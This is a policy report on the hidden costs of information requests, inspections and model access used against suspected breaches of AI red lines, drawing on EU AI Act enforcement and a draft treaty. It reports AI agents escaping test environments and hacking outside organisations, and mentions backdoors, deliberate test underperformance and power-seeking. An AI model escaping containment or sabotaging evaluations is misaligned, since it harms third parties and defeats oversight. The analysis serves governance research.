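# Hidden costs of cheap and reversible responses to suspected AI breaches

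## Why low-level responses are thought to be cheap and reversible

An AI red line is a rule that forbids a particular use or behaviour of AI systems outright. When a state or company appears to have crossed one, the authority that enforces the rule rarely has proof at first. Its evidence may be an unexplained rise in a building's electricity use or one employee's account. A common proposal is to begin with mild steps, such as asking the party to explain itself, requesting documents, inspecting a site or monitoring it for a while. Supporters usually argue that these steps are cheap and reversible, so a mistaken suspicion should do little harm. This argument leaves out some harms, such as an inspector learning a trade secret or a fall in the share price of a company under investigation.

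### Red lines, suspicions and findings

*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy website, defines red lines as specific, non-negotiable prohibitions on AI uses and behaviours that are too dangerous or unethical to permit. Some restrict how people use AI, such as a ban on mass surveillance that applies to whoever deploys the system, even if the system is capable of it. Others require developers to design models that behave in certain ways, such as refusing to help with a biological weapon whatever the user tells them to do. The post supports the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign launched in September 2025 that asked governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026.

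A suspected breach is a possible violation of such a rule for which the evidence does not yet support a formal finding. Unlike a suspicion, a finding requires an authorized body to weigh the evidence and reach a decision, normally after hearing the accused, and it can lead to penalties.

A suspected breach may be in doubt because the facts are unclear (for example, whether a building contains undeclared chips) or because it is unclear what the rule covers. The same post describes a grey area between clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable conduct, and gives "power-seeking" by an AI system as a hard case. A system that acquires more computing power to finish a harmless task might or might not count. Self-replication is easier to define because it involves identifiable actions. The type of doubt affects the choice of response. Documents and inspections can settle a question of fact, but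 even a full inspection may leave a dispute over what the rule covers unresolved.

No binding international treaty on AI red lines appears to exist yet, so there is no treaty procedure for suspected breaches. The nearest thing is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which is legally binding on states that join it and has the broad aim of keeping the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories in June 2026 and announced the European Union's ratification in May. The convention enters into force only after five states have ratified it, at least three of them Council of Europe members (Wahl, *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*).

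Talks on narrower subjects have produced less. In November 2026 a United Nations conference on autonomous weapons ended with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). A proposal by seven countries to start negotiating actual rules failed. Earlier that month governments and seven AI companies backed a call from Paris for independent assessments and better incident reporting. The French presidency's communiqué included no timetable or sanctions regime, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

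### The argument for starting low

The case for low-level responses (consultations, requests for information, inspections and periods of monitoring that come before any finding) has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Evidence of a breach comes in degrees.
2. Severe responses need strong evidence.
3. Waiting for strong evidence can be dangerous.
4. Low-level responses do little harm if the suspicion is false, and the authority can undo them.
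5. So authorities should act early at a low level, and keep a high threshold for declaring a breach.

The result is a ladder of responses in order of severity, where each step, or rung, requires more confidence than the one before.

Evidence of hidden AI chips varies in strength. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with commentary, lists ways governments might find them: supply-chain tracking, power monitoring, intelligence gathering, whistleblowers and inspections. Heavy power use alone is consistent with many kinds of building. A report from a whistleblower who has seen the racks would make the suspicion much stronger, but it still wouldn't establish how many chips there are.

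The second premise rests on how much harm a mistake would do. The most severe measures in that draft include military strikes on AI hardware, and nobody can undo a strike on the wrong building. Fines are milder and a court can cancel them, but a large fine on an innocent company is still a serious wrong.

Work on AI incidents gives some support to the third premise. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado propose eight criteria for escalating an incident across borders. They would escalate a few kinds of event immediately, before anyone confirms harm: AI help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights (the numbers, learned in training, that make the model work), and loss of the developer's control. This is because a developer that discovers its weights were stolen can see little of what the thief does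 next, so a rule that waits for confirmed harm may trigger only after the chance to intervene has passed. Their proposal shows why an authority might need to act early, but it concerns alerts and coordination between governments and leaves open whether inspecting a suspect is the right early response.

A similar worry came up at a meeting of 76 experts in London in December 2025. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* records that several participants thought industry's demand for "quantifiable evidence" could leave some harms permanently unaddressed. They were discussing psychological manipulation, whose effects vary from person to person and often appear late. The worry applies less to a hidden data centre, where better evidence may arrive within a few days.

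By themselves, the first three premises leave authorities with a dilemma, because the evidence is too weak for a severe response and waiting is risky. The fourth premise resolves the dilemma, and it is the premise this report tests. If an inspection seriously harms a party that has complied, it also needs evidence in proportion to that harm, and authorities can no longer use the lowest-level responses on just any suspicion.

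This problem is worse when most suspicions are false. Suppose that one suspicion in ten is true and that an authority inspects every time. It then inspects nine compliant parties for each violator, so any harm an inspection does to a compliant party occurs nine times for each breach caught. Inspecting every time may still be worthwhile, but the harm per false alarm (a suspicion against a party that has complied) has to be small for the policy to look as easy as the argument suggests.

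### What "cheap", "reversible" and "harmless" mean

A response is *cheap* if its direct expense is small compared with the damage that the suspected breach could do. Direct expense means the money and staff time that the authority and the suspected party spend on the response, together with any interruption to their work. A hidden cost is harm from a response that its direct expense and duration do not reflect.

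A response can be called reversible because the authority can end the measure or because someone can undo its effects. The argument for low-level responses usually establishes the first but depends on the second. For example, an inspector who spends two days at a laboratory might see an unpublished training method. The authority can end the inspection, but the inspector will still know the method.

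*Harmless* is the strictest of these terms. A response is harmless if, once it ends, a compliant party and any innocent third party are no worse off than if the suspicion had never arisen, leaving aside direct expense. An inspection that is cheap and that the authority can stop at any time may still not be harmless.

The fourth premise requires only that the response do little harm. How little is enough depends on how likely the suspicion is to be true and how large the danger is. The fact that a response is cheap and can be stopped is not evidence that it does little harm, so someone has to look at the lasting effects of each step.

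### The European Union's ladder

The EU AI Act sets out a graduated set of responses for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and underlie most chatbots. The European Commission, acting through its AI Office, gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). In the European Commission's official text, *Article 91* covers requests for information, *Article 92* covers evaluations, *Article 93* covers required measures and *Article 101* covers fines.

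| Rung | What the Commission may do | What it needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Structured dialogue | Invite the provider to talks before a request under Articles 91 to 93 | No stated level of evidence |
| Information request (Article 91) | Require the provider's documentation and further information | The additional information must be necessary for assessing compliance |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test the model, with access that can extend to source code | Consultation of the Act's Board, and either insufficient information under Article 91 or a systemic risk to investigate |
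| Measures (Article 93) | Require compliance or risk reduction; restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Necessity; for risk reduction, a serious and substantiated concern from an evaluation |
| Fine (Article 101) | Impose up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | A finding of intentional or negligent misconduct, after preliminary findings and a chance to be heard |

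More severe measures require more evidence, which is broadly consistent with the argument. However, the AI Office doesn't have to hold the dialogue, and a provider must answer an information request. A provider that has broken no other rule can still be fined for ignoring a request, giving a misleading answer or refusing access to its model.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) set out detailed rules in July, which have been in force since 10 August according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Evaluators may obtain the model's weights and access to the infrastructure that hosts it, and their access can match that of the provider's own employees. Where the confidentiality of the evaluation requires it, the Commission can also make the provider switch off logs of the evaluators' activity. Outside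 experts must keep what they learn confidential and maintain security protocols, and a provider may object to an expert who lacks independence or expertise. Even with these safeguards, an evaluation can give evaluators access to the most valuable things a developer owns, although it is a lower-level step than a finding of breach.

The regulation also lets the Commission skip the milder steps in urgent cases, where there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission can then keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings. It needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence at first sight points to an infringement.

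Ending a case does not fully return the provider to its original position. The Commission can reopen closed proceedings if, for example, it relied on incomplete information or the model's risks change significantly. Even an invitation to a structured dialogue restarts the five-year period within which the Commission may impose a fine. For a single act on 1 March 2027, the power to fine would run out around 1 March 2032 without any interruption. An invitation to talks on 1 February 2032 would extend it to about 1 February 2037, close to the ten-year maximum that applies if there are no court proceedings. A provider that did nothing wrong has no fine to fear, but a case remains possible for years after the talks end.

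### The inspections in the 2025 draft agreement

The other ladder is only a proposal. It comes from a draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligent AI. The draft proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations, a count of the arithmetic involved. Any cluster of chips with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. The team says its numbers are best guesses.

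A state with a concern first notifies the state it suspects, which has 36 hours to acknowledge and five days to clarify. If that fails, the treaty's Executive Council can gather documents and hold closed technical sessions. It can also order a challenge inspection, which one treaty member demands on short notice at a site of another member it suspects. The idea comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention. An inspection requires "credible information" and the consensus of the Council. Since the United States and China would be the Council's initial members, either could block an inspection of itself.

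Once the Council agrees, the host state must open the site within 24 hours. Foreign officials may watch the site in the meantime and search people and vehicles that leave. Both the host state and the state that asked for the inspection must approve the inspectors, and no state has to accept more than 20 inspections a year unless the Council changes the limit. If only one suspicion in ten were true, 18 of those 20 inspections would be of sites that had complied.

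Under the draft, inspectors may pass to the Council only what is relevant to the treaty. But the treaty's technical body must give the United States and China everything it receives or generates, including inspection results, without filtering. The protection of a third country's secrets unrelated to the treaty therefore depends largely on inspectors keeping them out of their results.

If the Council finds a violation, it can require extra monitoring or the surrender of hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military attack. A separate article lets an individual state take Protective Actions without a prior Council finding if it has "credible evidence" of a prohibited project. The Council reviews the action afterwards. Protective Actions are a last resort, and except in emergencies, sanctions or similar steps must come first. The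 evidence standard is worded almost the same way for an inspection as for an attack, so a state that receives an inspection request might reasonably wonder whether its accuser is preparing to attack.

A low-level response can carry four kinds of hidden cost. *Escalation* occurs when a rival state sees the response as a threat, or as preparation for one, and reacts. *Leakage* occurs when secrets reach people who should not have them, through a document, an inspector or a monitoring device. *Stigma* is the damage to a party's standing when others treat suspicion as guilt. *Market loss* is what a company and its shareholders lose when investors or customers react to the news. Even the lowest-level responses can cause any of these, and calling off the inquiry does not by itself repair the damage.

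## What requests for information and consultations disclose

A request for information can leak information at every stage, even though it looks like the mildest formal step an authority can take because nobody enters a building or touches a model. The suspected party learns from the questions what the authority knows. The answer describes the party's weak points and defences. The authority then stores the answer, where an intruder may find it, and the press may learn of the inquiry. The European Union's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic, two American AI developers, went through each of these stages in the second half of 2026.

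### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The inquiries began with informal contact. That summer, AI agents at both companies had broken out of test environments and hacked outside organisations, including Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In late July, Commission officials told Reuters that both companies had informed them before going public, and that the officials would see whether a more formal follow-up was needed, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. The Commission could not yet compel an answer because, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains, its AI Office could engage with providers only informally until 2 August.

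The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which must be wrong, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had reported the requests on 26 August. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing their models. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. She did not name the recipients.

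Euractiv reports that companies had a legal duty to answer the documents, even though the title, "Simple request for information", makes them sound optional. Mondaq's legal analysis also describes such requests to model providers as binding. According to Euractiv, if a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too.

In early October Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received questions, as had companies in China, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The inquiries then turned to the incidents themselves, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating both companies over the hacks. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them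 insufficient, according to Constantin's summary of the Euronews report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Bloomberg later reported that the Commission wanted more detail about the breaches and asked whether they had affected EU-based organisations. KultureGeek, a French technology site, adds that the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred and how the companies had changed their risk assessments since. The site dates the replies to 24 November. The Commission has confirmed that both companies replied.

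On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, perhaps that month or in January, citing sources who asked for anonymity because the information was confidential. A Commission spokesperson responded that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Two days later the Commission had still not announced proceedings, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

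### What the question gives away

Article 91 of the AI Act requires the Commission to state the legal basis and purpose of each request, the information it wants and the deadline. This protects the provider, which needs to know a request's purpose to answer or contest it sensibly, but it also shows the provider where the inquiry is heading.

The October question about organisations based in the EU is an example. Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover models still being tested. A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico, an Italian technology site, replied that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face. On that theory, any further European victims would strengthen the Commission's case. A lawyer for either company could infer from the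 question that the Commission did not yet have a full list of European victims.

This probably did the Commission little harm, since the incidents were already public. The harm is much greater when the evidence is secret. Suppose a government learns from an intercepted message that a company keeps undeclared AI chips in a particular warehouse. If it asks the company about that warehouse, the company knows which site to empty. If only a few people knew about the chips, the company can also guess how the government found out, and it may change how it communicates or look for an informant.

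Regulators can also expose informants when they follow up on a report. The Commission has launched a tool through which technology workers can report possible violations confidentially, according to Financial Express. The tool hides the worker's name, but if the Commission asks the company a question specific enough to make use of the report, the question could still point to the small team that had the information. This risk exists even if the suspicion turns out to be false, because an innocent company can recognise the detail just as easily. An authority that counts only the harm to the accused will overlook the harm to its sources and to its own ability to detect the next breach.

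An authority can hide what it knows by asking a broader question, but answering it requires the other party to reveal more. In the warehouse example, the government could ask the company to list every site where it keeps AI chips. The company would then learn much less about the evidence, but an innocent company would have to reveal all its sites to clear up a suspicion about one.

Sending the same question to many companies is another way to hide a suspicion. Virkkunen said in October that the security questions had gone to about ten companies with the most advanced models, so receiving them was weak evidence that the Commission suspected a particular company. The concealment was incomplete, because she had told Euractiv in August that some providers had received no request, as the Commission was already in close dialogue with them. Asking many companies also gives the authority more sensitive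 answers to protect. And it cannot disguise a question about a specific event, such as the hack of Hugging Face, because that question makes sense only for the company involved.

### What the answer contains

An honest answer to the August question about theft can be dangerous. To show that its models are well protected, a developer has to describe who can reach the weights, how it separates its networks and how it would notice an intruder. The description that a regulator can use to judge compliance could also help a thief plan a theft, a problem known as the transparency-security trade-off.

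The fines for misleading answers make the problem worse, because a company risks a fine if it leaves out weaknesses it has yet to fix. A careful company will therefore tend to give the answer that includes them, which would do the most damage if it leaked.

Answers about an incident can also expose third parties. KultureGeek's account of the Anthropic incidents mentions a testing partner that had misconfigured its environment, and outside organisations with weak passwords and poorly protected services. If a reply identifies those organisations and their flaws, a leak could harm them even though nobody suspected them of anything.

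Some of what the Commission asked about was already public because both companies had published accounts of what happened. The hidden cost of an answer depends on what it adds to the public record, so an authority can reduce it by reading published material first and asking only for what is missing.

Consultations expose less sensitive information than formal requests because the company decides what to say. It can describe an incident in general terms, or explain a security measure aloud without handing over a document. It can also leave out whatever would hurt it. The AI Office's decision to send formal requests after receiving voluntary documents suggests that it had learned too little from consultation. An authority that moves from talks to a binding request gets better evidence but also more sensitive material.

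### The stored answer as a target

Once an authority has the answers, their safety depends on its own computer security. A US federal programme to protect chemical plants from terrorism required facilities to report their hazardous chemicals and explain how they guarded them. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) stored these submissions online in its Chemical Security Assessment Tool. An intruder had access to part of that system from 23 to 26 January 2024.

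CISA told the affected facilities in June that the intruder might have seen several kinds of record:

- surveys of the chemicals a facility held;
- assessments of its vulnerabilities;
- its site security plan;
- personal details of people whom the facility had submitted for checks against terrorist lists;
- the accounts of people who used the system.

CISA found no evidence that anyone had copied data out of the system. The records were encrypted, and it said the keys were hidden from the kind of access the intruder had. The case doesn't show that anyone stole a security plan or that an attack on a plant followed, but it does show that an intruder can reach a regulator's collection of security plans even when the regulator specialises in cyber defence. It also shows that the people who supplied the information may wait months to hear of a possible leak, as they did here for about five months.

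A central collection of security information is an attractive target. If about ten leading AI developers have each told the AI Office how they protect their models, an intruder there might learn the defences of most of the industry at once. There is no public evidence that this has happened.

The risk also grows with time. Suppose, for illustration, that an authority's files have a 2% chance of a serious breach each year and that the years are independent. Over ten years, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.98<sup>10</sup>, or about 18%. If the authority deletes the files after one year, the chance stays at 2%. The harm from a breach may fall as the answers age, because companies replace their defences. But a description of a building's layout or a training method can stay useful for much longer.

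### How the inquiry becomes public

In the EU case, the Commission disclosed that it had sent requests, while Bloomberg reported the plan to open formal proceedings, citing anonymous sources.

The companies' replies seem to have stayed secret. Bloomberg's report describes the questions and the planned next step, but nothing that either company wrote in response. One likely reason is that many people have to know an inquiry exists, including officials, lawyers and the company's own staff, and any of them can pass that on in one sentence. A technical reply is long, and fewer people have a copy.

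The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, handled its inquiry more quietly. Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reported that an FTC official confirmed an industry-wide investigation on 30 September 2026, after the New York Post had broken the news. Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reported that the investigation had been running for weeks and had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. Confidentiality delayed the publicity but did not prevent it, and the delay may have led people who first heard of the investigation in late September to assume that the hack had prompted it.

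These two cases are weak evidence of how often inquiries leak, because inquiries that stay secret can't be counted and both cases involved some of the most closely watched companies in the world. An authority that writes to such a company should still plan for publicity. It should decide beforehand what it will say if the inquiry becomes public, and whether its evidence is strong enough to justify the effect on the company.

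### Limiting the damage

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the authorities that apply it to keep what they learn confidential. Recital 167, in the Act's preamble, lists what this duty should protect, including trade secrets, national security and the integrity of legal proceedings. The duty extends to outsiders who help the European Commission. According to the Commission, members of the AI Office's scientific panel, which held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October, have each signed a declaration of confidentiality. These promises reduce deliberate disclosure by people who fear the consequences, but they don't protect against intruders and did not stop the people who spoke to Bloomberg.

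One company's secrets can also reach a rival through the case file, a risk that the implementing regulation of July 2026 addresses. When the European Commission sends a provider its preliminary findings, the provider gains a right to see the file, which may contain documents from competitors or customers. The Commission gives the provider itself only redacted copies of the documents cited in the findings. Named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may read the full versions, on condition that they don't pass on the contents. They must tell the Commission if they go to work for the provider or a competitor during the investigation or in the three years after it. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document even from them.

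These rules may discourage cooperation, because anyone who voluntarily supplies documents for such proceedings agrees that the Commission may give access to them under these conditions. A competitor or customer that wants to help has to accept that the accused company's advisers may read what it sends.

Narrow questions limit the damage at an earlier stage, because an authority cannot leak information it never received. Article 78 requires authorities to request only data that is strictly necessary for their task. For the August question about theft, the AI Office might need to know whether a developer requires two people to approve any copying of the weights. It would not usually need the approvers' names or the server's location. However, a narrow question also reveals more about what the authority already knows, which is a drawback when the evidence is secret.

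An authority can also read the most sensitive answers at the company's premises and leave the documents there. The July regulation provides for the reverse, letting the Commission require the accused company's advisers to read some documents at the Commission's premises. If officials went to the company instead, the authority would store only their notes, and an intruder would find much less. However, the company could later alter or lose the originals. The authority can detect changes by keeping a cryptographic hash of each document, a short string that changes if anyone edits the file, but it can't use the hash to recover a document the company has destroyed. Reading on site works better for a security plan, which an expert can assess in a day, than for months of computer logs.

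Deletion limits how long the remaining files are at risk. Article 78 already requires authorities to delete data once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. But the authority judges when the need has ended, and it will usually have a reason to wait. The Commission can reopen a closed case, for instance, and would then want the old answers. A fixed date, which the authority could extend only by giving reasons, would be easier for the company to check. In the CISA case, files were kept after their purpose had ended. The security plans were still in the system at the time of the intrusion, about six months after Congress let the legal authority for the chemical programme expire in July 2023.

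### Why secrecy brings in evidence, and what it costs

Confidentiality also affects how much evidence an authority receives. The political scientists Carnegie and Carson studied this in *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019). A government that has discovered another state's violation through spying often wants to expose it. But publishing the evidence may reveal the source, which the violator can then cut off. The government may therefore keep quiet, leaving the violation unpunished. An international organisation can ease the dilemma if it can receive, check and act on the evidence without publishing it.

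Carnegie and Carson tested this on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, using data on intelligence disclosures to the agency and on cases of nuclear proliferation. They found that after the agency improved its protection of secrets, governments shared more intelligence and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. The first result follows closely from the theory, but the second is harder to attribute to secrecy because the agency's inspection powers and world politics also changed over the period.

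Their argument exposes a problem in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which requires its technical body to share everything it receives with the United States and China. If an American agency gave the body an intercepted message about a Chinese data centre, it would in effect be giving the message to China. Each government would therefore have good reason to withhold its best evidence. The body would then have to start its inquiries from weaker suspicions, and more of its requests would go to parties that had complied.

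OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their incidents before telling the public. A company that expects its early warnings to appear in the newspapers is likely to give fewer of them or have its lawyers write them.

Secrecy reduces accountability. Carnegie and Carson point out that it gives influence to the governments that hold the intelligence, since they can choose which violations to report. If the organisation cannot show the evidence, other members have to take its word that the selection is fair. Secrecy also puts the accused at a disadvantage. Under the EU rules, a provider has no right to see the file until the Commission issues preliminary findings, so it answers the first questions without knowing what prompted them.

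Secrecy can also protect companies from legitimate scrutiny. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that Article 78 favours companies by letting them claim trade secrets with little proof, while regulators may disclose those secrets only when strictly necessary. The second point misreads the Act, which uses "strictly necessary" to limit what authorities may request. The first is more persuasive. If an authority accepts trade secret claims without checking them, a company can use them to hide embarrassing facts as well as valuable ones.

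Outsiders cannot tell whether an authority dropped a case because the company complied or because the authority came under pressure. This matters in the EU's inquiries, since President Trump already accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. An authority can give the public something to check without revealing companies' answers, for example by publishing the number of requests it has sent, their subjects and, after a delay, how each one ended. Virkkunen has given some of this information publicly, but in October she said that about 20 companies had received questions about copyright, whereas Euractiv had reported more than 30 in August.

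## What access to model weights and training data exposes

An authority that doubts a company's written answers can ask to examine the model itself. Under EU rules, evaluators may even obtain the weights. An examination can show whether the company's answers were true, but an inspector with more access can also take away more information about the model.

### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

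Two papers from January 2026 examine this trade-off. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues sort outside access to a model by depth. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues ask how much confidence an outside audit of a leading AI developer can give.

With black-box access, an inspector sends the model requests and reads its outputs. The developer may also show the model's written reasoning, switch off filters or supply a version without safety training. Such access can settle whether the model does something forbidden when asked. If a rule requires a model to refuse to help with a biological weapon, one useful answer is strong evidence of a breach. Refusals prove much less, because nobody can try every request. If a model misbehaves on one request in a million, an inspector who sends 10,000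 random requests has only about a 1% chance of seeing it.

The inspector leaves with transcripts, which may contain dangerous instructions, but learns fairly little about how the developer built the model. Charnock and colleagues point out that a malicious evaluator could use the version of the model without safety training to help with a cyberattack.

Grey-box access gives an inspector a limited view inside the model. The inspector may see log-probabilities, which record how likely the model was to produce each possible next piece of text. If a forbidden reply to a request has a probability of one in a million, the inspector can find this directly from the log-probabilities, whereas an inspector who could only read outputs would need about a million tries to see the reply once. The inspector may also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on new data, to find out whether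 it can do something it refuses to do. If the model explains a dangerous procedure correctly after fine-tuning, it probably had the ability before, provided that the new data didn't teach it. However, the inspector can also use the log-probabilities to work out parts of the model's size and architecture, and records of how the fine-tuning defeated the safeguards would be useful to an attacker.

White-box access lets an inspector read and change the values a model computes as it processes text. It is the best way to look for a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off) or for a model that deliberately does badly in tests. It also exposes the most, because an inspector may be able to reconstruct parts of the model from these values without receiving the weights file, and an inspector who receives the file has the whole model. The evidence for its benefits comes from models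 whose weights are public. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried it on a closed model.

They think that companies could offer grey-box access today and that existing safeguards can manage most of the risk. One reason they give is that companies often accept outside assessments that no law requires, which suggests that the benefits outweigh the costs. This reasoning doesn't apply well to a suspected breach. A company that volunteers can choose the evaluator and negotiate the terms, but a suspect may have to admit inspectors it didn't choose, and under a treaty some of them might work for a rival state.

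Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors take most of the company's statements at face value and cannot detect intentional concealment. At the second, they gather direct evidence over months and can catch negligence or selective reporting, but they still assume that the company isn't deceiving them. At the third, auditors need white-box access and can detect most concealment, but the team considers this level very difficult at best to reach today. The fourth, meant to withstand a determined and well-funded cheat, appears infeasible.

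An authority investigating a suspected breach can't assume that the company is honest, so an audit at the first two levels may miss a concealed breach. An evaluation deep enough to find one would expose nearly everything the developer owns. The price of an audit is a poor guide to that exposure. Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate $300,000 to $600,000 for an audit at the first level, $1 million or more at the second, and several million dollars a year at higher levels. Those sums are small compared with the damage a serious breach could do, so even the deepest audit could count as cheap.

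Deep access is also of little use to evaluators who don't have enough time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. In a week, evaluators can't design new tests or make much use of extra information. They can still copy a file or learn a method on the first day, so a short inspection with deep access carries most of the leakage risk of a longer one but produces little of the evidence.

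### Source code and internal test results

Source code can show whether a developer's software contains a step the rules require, such as a filter that removes text about dangerous viruses from the training data. The code alone doesn't prove that the company ran that version.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest another use for temporary access to a developer's code. Inspectors might want to tell from power consumption what a data center is doing, which is hard to do reliably. Access to the code would give them examples in which they know both the program and its power use, and they could compare later readings with these. The inspectors would then have seen the developer's training method written out in full, which a competitor could use more easily than a general description.

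Internal test results can establish what a company knew and when. This matters for penalties, since an EU fine requires intentional or negligent misconduct. If a developer found a dangerous ability in its own tests in March and released the model unchanged in April, the dates alone are strong evidence. The full reports may also describe dangerous biology, weak points in the safeguards, or unannounced products.

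A company can instead answer yes or no to a question about its tests. OpenAI once confirmed to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. The answer revealed almost nothing, but METR had to trust that it was true.

METR had much deeper access at Anthropic in 2026, where it spent 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up the company's research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic had invited the review, which wasn't a response to a breach. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the company supplied a private version of its risk report and other unpublished data. METR agreed that the models of mid-July had posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's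 early warning threshold. The access gave an outsider grounds to question the company on a specific point but didn't settle it, and an authority that demands internal data should expect some of it to be just as hard to interpret.

### Training data

Much of a model's training data describes or belongs to people other than the developer, so a leak can harm people outside the dispute. Access to the data can settle whether the developer used forbidden material or skipped a filter it claimed to apply. It can also suggest what the model can do, but only testing can confirm that.

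The least revealing option in Charnock and colleagues' scheme is a list of the topics the developer excluded from the training data and the sensitive ones it kept. A more revealing option is to give the share of the data that has both peaceful and harmful uses, with an estimate of how much of it got past the filters. The most revealing option is a detailed breakdown of the datasets and of how the developer selected and cleaned them, along with controlled queries of the data. As of January 2026, no leading developer appeared to have gone beyond the first option.

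Leaked personal data, such as medical records or customers' conversations, can hurt the people it describes, and they can't change their medical history afterward. Brundage and colleagues note that privacy law limits access to some datasets for anyone, including auditors. A publisher might also license its archive to a developer for training but forbid the developer to share copies, so an innocent company could have to either break its contract or refuse an inspector's request.

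The developer's trade secrets in the training data are mostly which sources it used, in what proportions, and how it generated artificial examples. Inspectors checking for one forbidden source may see all of this. Classified text is the hardest case, because a company that trains a model for a defence ministry may have no right to show the data to a civilian regulator, let alone to foreign inspectors. Export controls can also prevent foreign nationals from seeing some technical information, even if it isn't classified.

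An inspector can avoid copying the data by asking a computer only for counts, but counts can also reveal private information. Suppose an inspector asks how many patients in a dataset have a certain disease, then asks again leaving out one street. If the answers are 41 and 40, one patient on that street has the disease. The developer can refuse to answer such narrow questions or add small random errors to the counts, but both make it harder to find rare material, which may be what the inspector is looking for.

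### Why the loss is permanent

A model's weights are a file, and anyone who has a copy can make more. The developer can withdraw the model from sale and a court can order the holder to delete it, but neither can be sure that no copy remains. A company can make a stolen password useless by changing it, but training a new model does not disable a stolen one. Whoever holds the stolen model can also train it to stop refusing requests.

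One safeguard is to limit how fast data can leave the building. Take a model with one trillion parameters (another name for the weights), stored at one byte each. The file is 1 terabyte, or 8 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits. Copying it takes:

- at 1 gigabit per second, 8 × 10<sup>12</sup> ÷ 10<sup>9</sup> = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours;
- at 1 megabit per second, 8 × 10<sup>12</sup> ÷ 10<sup>6</sup> = 8,000,000 seconds, or about 93 days.

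During a two-day inspection, someone using the slower connection continuously could take about 2% of the model. Copying all of it would take 93 days, giving the security team weeks to notice the traffic. If the thief could compress the file to half a byte per parameter, that would fall to about 46 days. The slower connection does not stop someone from walking out with a storage drive, so the building also needs searches.

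A transfer limit also doesn't protect know-how. A clear description of a training method might take 2,000 words, or about 12,000 bytes, which would cross the slower connection in a tenth of a second. A recipe for mixing training data could fit on one page, and an inspector who understands either the method or the recipe can remember it.

Developers take this risk seriously. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could accelerate other developers. Some of the redacted material was hard to describe without revealing the secret. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions by saying that the details could show others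 how to go faster. Anthropic has a commercial interest in saying so, and outsiders can't check the claim against the missing text. The redactions keep the details from readers of the report, but not from METR's staff, who have already seen them.

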